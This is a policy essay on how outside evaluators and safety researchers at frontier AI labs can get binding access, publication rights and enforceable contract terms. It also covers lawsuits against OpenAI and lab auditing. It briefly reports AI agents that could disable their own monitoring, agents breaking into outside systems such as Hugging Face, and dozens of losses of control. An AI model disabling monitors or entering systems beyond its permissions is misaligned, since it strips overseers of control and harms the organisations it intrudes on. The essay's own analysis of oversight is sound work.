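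Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a way for an agent to switch off its monitor. There is much less reason to delay a finding that a company's tests are too easy or that staff ignored a warning, because publishing it would not help an attacker. The contract could allow a 60-day delay for exploitable flaws and none for findings that would not help an attacker, so that a single security flaw would not hold up the whole report.

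A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an evaluator and a lab. OpenAI's protocols include such periods, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. Labs worry that an evaluator will take their secrets to a competitor, while the public worries that an evaluator who hopes for a job at the lab will go easy on it. People often move between evaluators and labs. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and the economist Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR.

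American audit law in effect makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the company they audited. A similar wait for evaluators who want to join a lab they assessed would remove most of the temptation to favor it. A ban on joining any competing lab protects only the first lab's secrets, and it can restrict an evaluator's job options just as a non-compete restricts an employee's. If a lab wants that protection, it could pay the evaluator for the waiting period, provided the payment doesn't depend on her report's conclusions.

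Anthropic also protects its secrets by keeping the embedded team's work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks without restricting where anyone works next, but the team loses the help of colleagues who might notice its mistakes.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Much of the criticism concerns the gap between OpenAI's agreements and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In the invented incident, an assessor with Slack access could have found out about the changed settings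 from the team's messages, without exposing the engineer.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI keeps too much control because it can approve members of some assessment teams, choose which staff they meet and set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article also points out that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as less expansive than METR had proposed. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

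The most convincing support for the critics comes from Transluce, which says its own access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access and has no obvious reason to belittle its agreement. Apollo announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access" seven weeks after calling for access equivalent to an employee's. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

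OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the claims being assessed.

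The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small. A company that has never let outsiders read its training data may learn something from a six-week trial, and broad access would be of little use to a team with time to examine only a fraction of the material. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. But the absence of standards does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it gave METR access much closer to an employee's.

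Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its examiner or dismiss one. American bank examiners also generally keep their findings confidential, which is tolerable because their agency can order the bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic and relies mainly on publication for influence, so a restriction on publishing weakens METR far more than it would weaken a regulator.

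### Independence by permission

In the closest earlier experiment, Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' political attitudes during the 2020 presidential election. Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what their papers concluded. Only Meta's employees could handle the raw data.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In "Independence by permission" (*Science*, 2023), he concluded that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he thought the project should not be a model for later collaborations, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Meta had designed the arrangement, and its staff knew what data the company held, whereas the academics could ask only for data they knew about.

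In 2024, another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to its news feed around the election, during one of the experiments. They argued that the ordinary feed, which the experiment used for comparison, had therefore contained less misinformation than usual. The original researchers stood by their findings. Whoever is right, outside researchers can publish an honest result without knowing enough about the company to see how unusual the conditions were.

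The evaluators of 2026 have some advantages over the academics who worked with Meta. METR can look around Anthropic's systems, so it may find things it did not know to ask for. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so the public can see at least part of what the lab allowed. But the list can't include requests for documents Transluce doesn't know exist, and with six weeks and a handful of models, it may not learn of many.

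Evaluators also have to get their permission renewed. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will probably negotiate them while it writes up the pilot. If OpenAI dislikes the pilot report, it can offer less access for the fuller assessment without breaking any term that Transluce has described. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing on the minimum access for the fuller assessment before the pilot began.

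## Making the terms enforceable and checking that they work

A researcher or evaluator who negotiates good terms can still lose their protection if the lab can rewrite them later or if nobody can make the lab comply. Both risks depend largely on whether the lab made its promise in a contract, a company policy or a public pledge.

| Type of promise | Who can change it | Who can sue if the lab breaks it |
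|---|---|---|
| Contract | The lab and the researcher together | Either of them, and anyone else to whom the contract gives that right |
| Company policy | The lab's managers or board | Usually nobody, unless a court treats the policy as part of a contract or a law requires the lab to follow it |
| Public pledge | The lab, at any time | Usually nobody, unless the pledge misled customers or investors |

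If a lab promises only in its staff handbook to review papers within 30 days, it can change the limit to 90. Putting the promise in a researcher's contract lets her demand a decision on day 31 and sue if she doesn't get one.

Courts put some limits on such changes. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers in 1986 that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared. It ended the policy in 1992, and some managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that an employer may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and takes away nothing that employees have already earned. A researcher whose protections are in a handbook would therefore get some warning of a change but could not stop it.

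### A promise that Anthropic could amend

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version does not commit Anthropic to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

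The argument about competitors is serious, but it means that the promise failed in the situation where it mattered most, since a company with no close rivals would lose little by pausing. Anthropic did change the promise openly, which is better than keeping the wording and ignoring it. It still reasons the same way about competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from its share prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

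Most of the terms a researcher needs, such as requiring Anthropic to answer a paper within 30 days or give written reasons for a dismissal, would give competitors little advantage. Guaranteeing computing power does set a lab back in a race, but a fixed amount sets it back much less than a pause would. A lab can therefore have good reasons to stay free to change a promise about all its models, but much weaker reasons to stay free to change one researcher's contract.

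### What makes a clause hold

A researcher could add an enforcement clause to protect the other clauses. The figures here are invented. The "outside recipient" is the director, public body or nonprofit that receives her safety reports.

> The lab may change these terms only with the researcher's written consent and after 30 days' notice to the outside recipient. No policy or handbook overrides them. The lab will not transfer the researcher's project to another company unless that company accepts these terms. For each promised chip-hour it fails to deliver, the lab will pay twice the market rental price into a named fund for outside safety research. When the contract begins, the lab will place $150,000 in an account that the researcher may use for legal advice and disputes about these terms. An arbitrator will decide disputes and publish each decision after removing secrets. The outside recipient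 may also enforce these terms.

**The rule on changes** has to cover changes the researcher agrees to as well as those the lab makes on its own. A lab could ask her to sign weaker terms on the day it offers her a new equity grant, and she might agree. The notice period gives her time to reconsider and lets someone outside the negotiation object.

A researcher's contract normally continues when a lab lists its shares on a stock exchange, because the lab remains the same legal entity. After a merger, the surviving company generally inherits the contract. In a sale of assets, however, the buyer can often choose which contracts to take. A company can also hire a lab's staff without buying the lab, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the employees of Inflection, an AI company, and paid to license its models. A researcher who moved in such a deal would need a new contract, because her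 old one would bind only the original lab, which would have little left to offer her. She could protect herself by having her original contract count this kind of deal as a good reason to resign, so that some of her equity vests.

The fixed payment is necessary because courts usually compensate people only for losses they can prove, and a researcher who received her salary but not the chips she was promised can't prove what she would have discovered. California courts generally uphold a payment agreed in advance unless it was unreasonable when the parties signed. English courts reject one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

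The size of the payment also affects whether the lab keeps its promise. Suppose the lab withholds 88,000 chip-hours that rent for $2.50 each, because its product team can earn $4 from each hour. If the lab has to pay only the rental price, it pays $220,000, earns $352,000 and gains $132,000. At twice the rental price, it would pay $440,000 and lose $88,000, so delivering the hours is better for it. The parties should record why they chose double, for example because replacing chips at short notice is expensive, in case a court asks. Just before a launch, an hour could be worth $10 to the product team, so the lab might break the promise anyway.

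Paying a fund instead of the researcher keeps her from gaining from a breach. But it also gives her less reason to sue, so someone else needs the right to sue.

**Legal costs** can stop a researcher from enforcing even a clear promise, since each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. A term that makes the lab pay her costs if she wins is risky in California, because the law there generally makes such one-sided terms apply to both sides, so she could owe the lab's costs if she loses. Money set aside at the start should avoid this problem, although $150,000 would not pay for a long trial.

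**Arbitration** is often quicker than court and makes it easier to protect secrets, and many American employers require it. But if the hearing and the decision are both private, a researcher can't find out whether the lab has already lost the same argument to a colleague. Court cases may take years, but they are mostly open, and a judge can seal particular documents. Publishing the arbitrator's decisions keeps much of the speed and lets other researchers learn from them.

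**Third-party rights** let someone outside the contract enforce a term, which helps most when the researcher has settled, left the country or become too frightened to act. American and English law generally allow this if the contract clearly grants the right. A committee of the lab's own board would be a poor choice of enforcer because it is unlikely to sue its own company. The committee would be more useful if it received notice of every breach and could veto changes to the contract.

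### Bodies with power over a lab

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five independent trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it.

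This power is too drastic for most disputes a researcher would have. If Anthropic failed to deliver her chips, the trustees could hardly replace half the board over it, and they have no general power to order the delivery. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust offers little protection against a decision that most people at the company support.

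The board's safety and risk committee looks better suited to receiving complaints. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive. But a researcher would still need a contract term that lets her contact them directly and requires them to answer.

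Shareholders have another way to enforce the terms, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit against its other duties if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so some employees could qualify, but not a researcher who took cash instead of equity to protect her independence. Courts also give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance these duties, so a particular promise would be difficult to enforce this way.

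In October 2025 OpenAI gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had been reviewing its recapitalisation. Under these undertakings, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require safeguards and stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend board meetings of the business but may not sit on its board. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation can appoint and remove those directors.

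OpenAI would find these undertakings harder to abandon than a policy, because two state attorneys general are monitoring them and can go to court. A researcher can't enforce them herself. She would have to persuade the committee or an attorney general to act, and either could decline. The committee could perhaps insist that OpenAI restore a cancelled safety test, since that concerns model safety, but the undertakings give it no clear role in deciding whether OpenAI dismissed someone unfairly.

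### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting its AI agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is for retaliation against staff, so the suit would not directly help the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

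California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI could still help future researchers by revealing what executives knew. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. To prove this, he will probably want internal warnings and the replies to them. Confidentiality agreements generally don't let a witness ignore a subpoena.

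Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits from the lawsuit. A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement could end the case before much of that evidence becomes public. Bonta says OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling him and says he has singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

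The suit also tests whether a state can enforce a public pledge. If Bonta can show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, he doesn't have to show that it owed anyone a safe test under a contract. He wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reported and fined both named defendants for each, the total would be about $400,000. But a court could count misleading communications instead. Johnson & Johnson owed California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted a very large number of them.

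Such suits may lead a lab's lawyers to conclude that it is safer not to publish safety research. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could disable monitoring, and its later paper on why more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A state could reduce the risk that labs withhold such work by treating prompt publication as a reason for a lower penalty, which researchers could then point out to the lawyers.

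People without a contract or a public office have also gone to court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Private plaintiffs under this law face a harder task than Bonta because they must show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect the civil penalties available to the state.

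### A yearly record

Lawsuits produce evidence slowly and only about labs that somebody sues. A lab could instead publish a few figures each year that show whether its promises to researchers work. Here is an invented record for a safety team of 50 people.

| Measure | Result | How the lab could improve the figure dishonestly | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 712,000 of 800,000 promised chip-hours (89%) | Deliver most of it after the launch | Monthly totals beside launch dates |
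| Papers | 40 submitted: 26 approved unchanged, 6 approved with changes, 5 delayed past the limit, 3 blocked | Persuade authors not to submit | Ask researchers anonymously about abandoned projects |
| Median review time | 21 days | Start counting late, or omit unfinished reviews | Count from the first submission and list every review over 30 days |
| Safety concerns | 18 raised, 15 closed | Close them without doing anything | State how many led to a change |
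| Departures | 2 dismissals, 7 resignations | Pressure people to resign | Confidential exit interviews by an outsider |

The lab would already have most of this information. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report certain dangers through an internal channel. The lab would need to agree on the definitions before the year begins, because otherwise it could later choose the ones that make it look best.

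Some of the figures are easy to misread. The median review took 21 days, but the eight papers that the lab delayed or blocked could each have taken a year without changing that figure. A rise in reported safety concerns may mean that the lab has become more dangerous or that its staff have become less afraid to report, so a lab with no reported concerns should worry readers more than one with 18.

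Departures are the most revealing measure but also the hardest to interpret. Suppose 12 of the 50 people had raised a concern, and four of them (33%) left during the year, compared with five of their 38 colleagues (13%). Retaliation could explain the gap, but so could chance. If concerns and departures were unrelated, at least four of the nine people who left would have raised a concern about one time in eight. People who are already unhappy may also be more likely both to complain and to leave. One year's figures are reason to ask questions, and figures from several labs over several years could support a firmer conclusion.

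Publishing such small numbers could also identify people. The lab could publish three-year totals and give the yearly details to an outside auditor.

### What auditors and raters can add

Without an auditor, the public has to trust a record the lab compiled about itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors verify labs' safety claims and examine how each company works as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The access they recommend includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor with this access could check the chip-hours against the lab's logs and ask researchers which papers they never submitted.

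The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception. For now, even auditors who checked the record thoroughly would be better at catching careless or selective reporting than a determined effort to deceive.

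To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, in either direction. Standard terms would prevent a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. In November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI agreed different terms with each of its evaluators. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that might receive audit contracts, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have experience of the problems but also an interest in demand for audits.

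An auditor must also assess whether the lab's promises are adequate. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is sufficient. A lab can drop a promise and still pass a later compliance review, because the promise is no longer part of the framework. In the most minimal version they describe, the public would learn only that a review had taken place, which would not help a researcher who wants to know whether the lab blocks papers. In the most thorough version, the company publishes a summary and gives the details privately to key stakeholders.

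Published ratings of whistleblowing policies have mostly had to judge companies' written terms. In the July 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full policy, and that it had done so only after press reports about its exit agreements. Publication lets outsiders find bad terms and job applicants compare employers, but it is weak evidence of how a company treats people who use the policy. OpenAI's lead on this measure in 2025 did not prevent the dispute over its October 2026 dismissals. A rater could learn more by asking each lab how many people raised concerns, what changed as a result, and how many of those people still work there.
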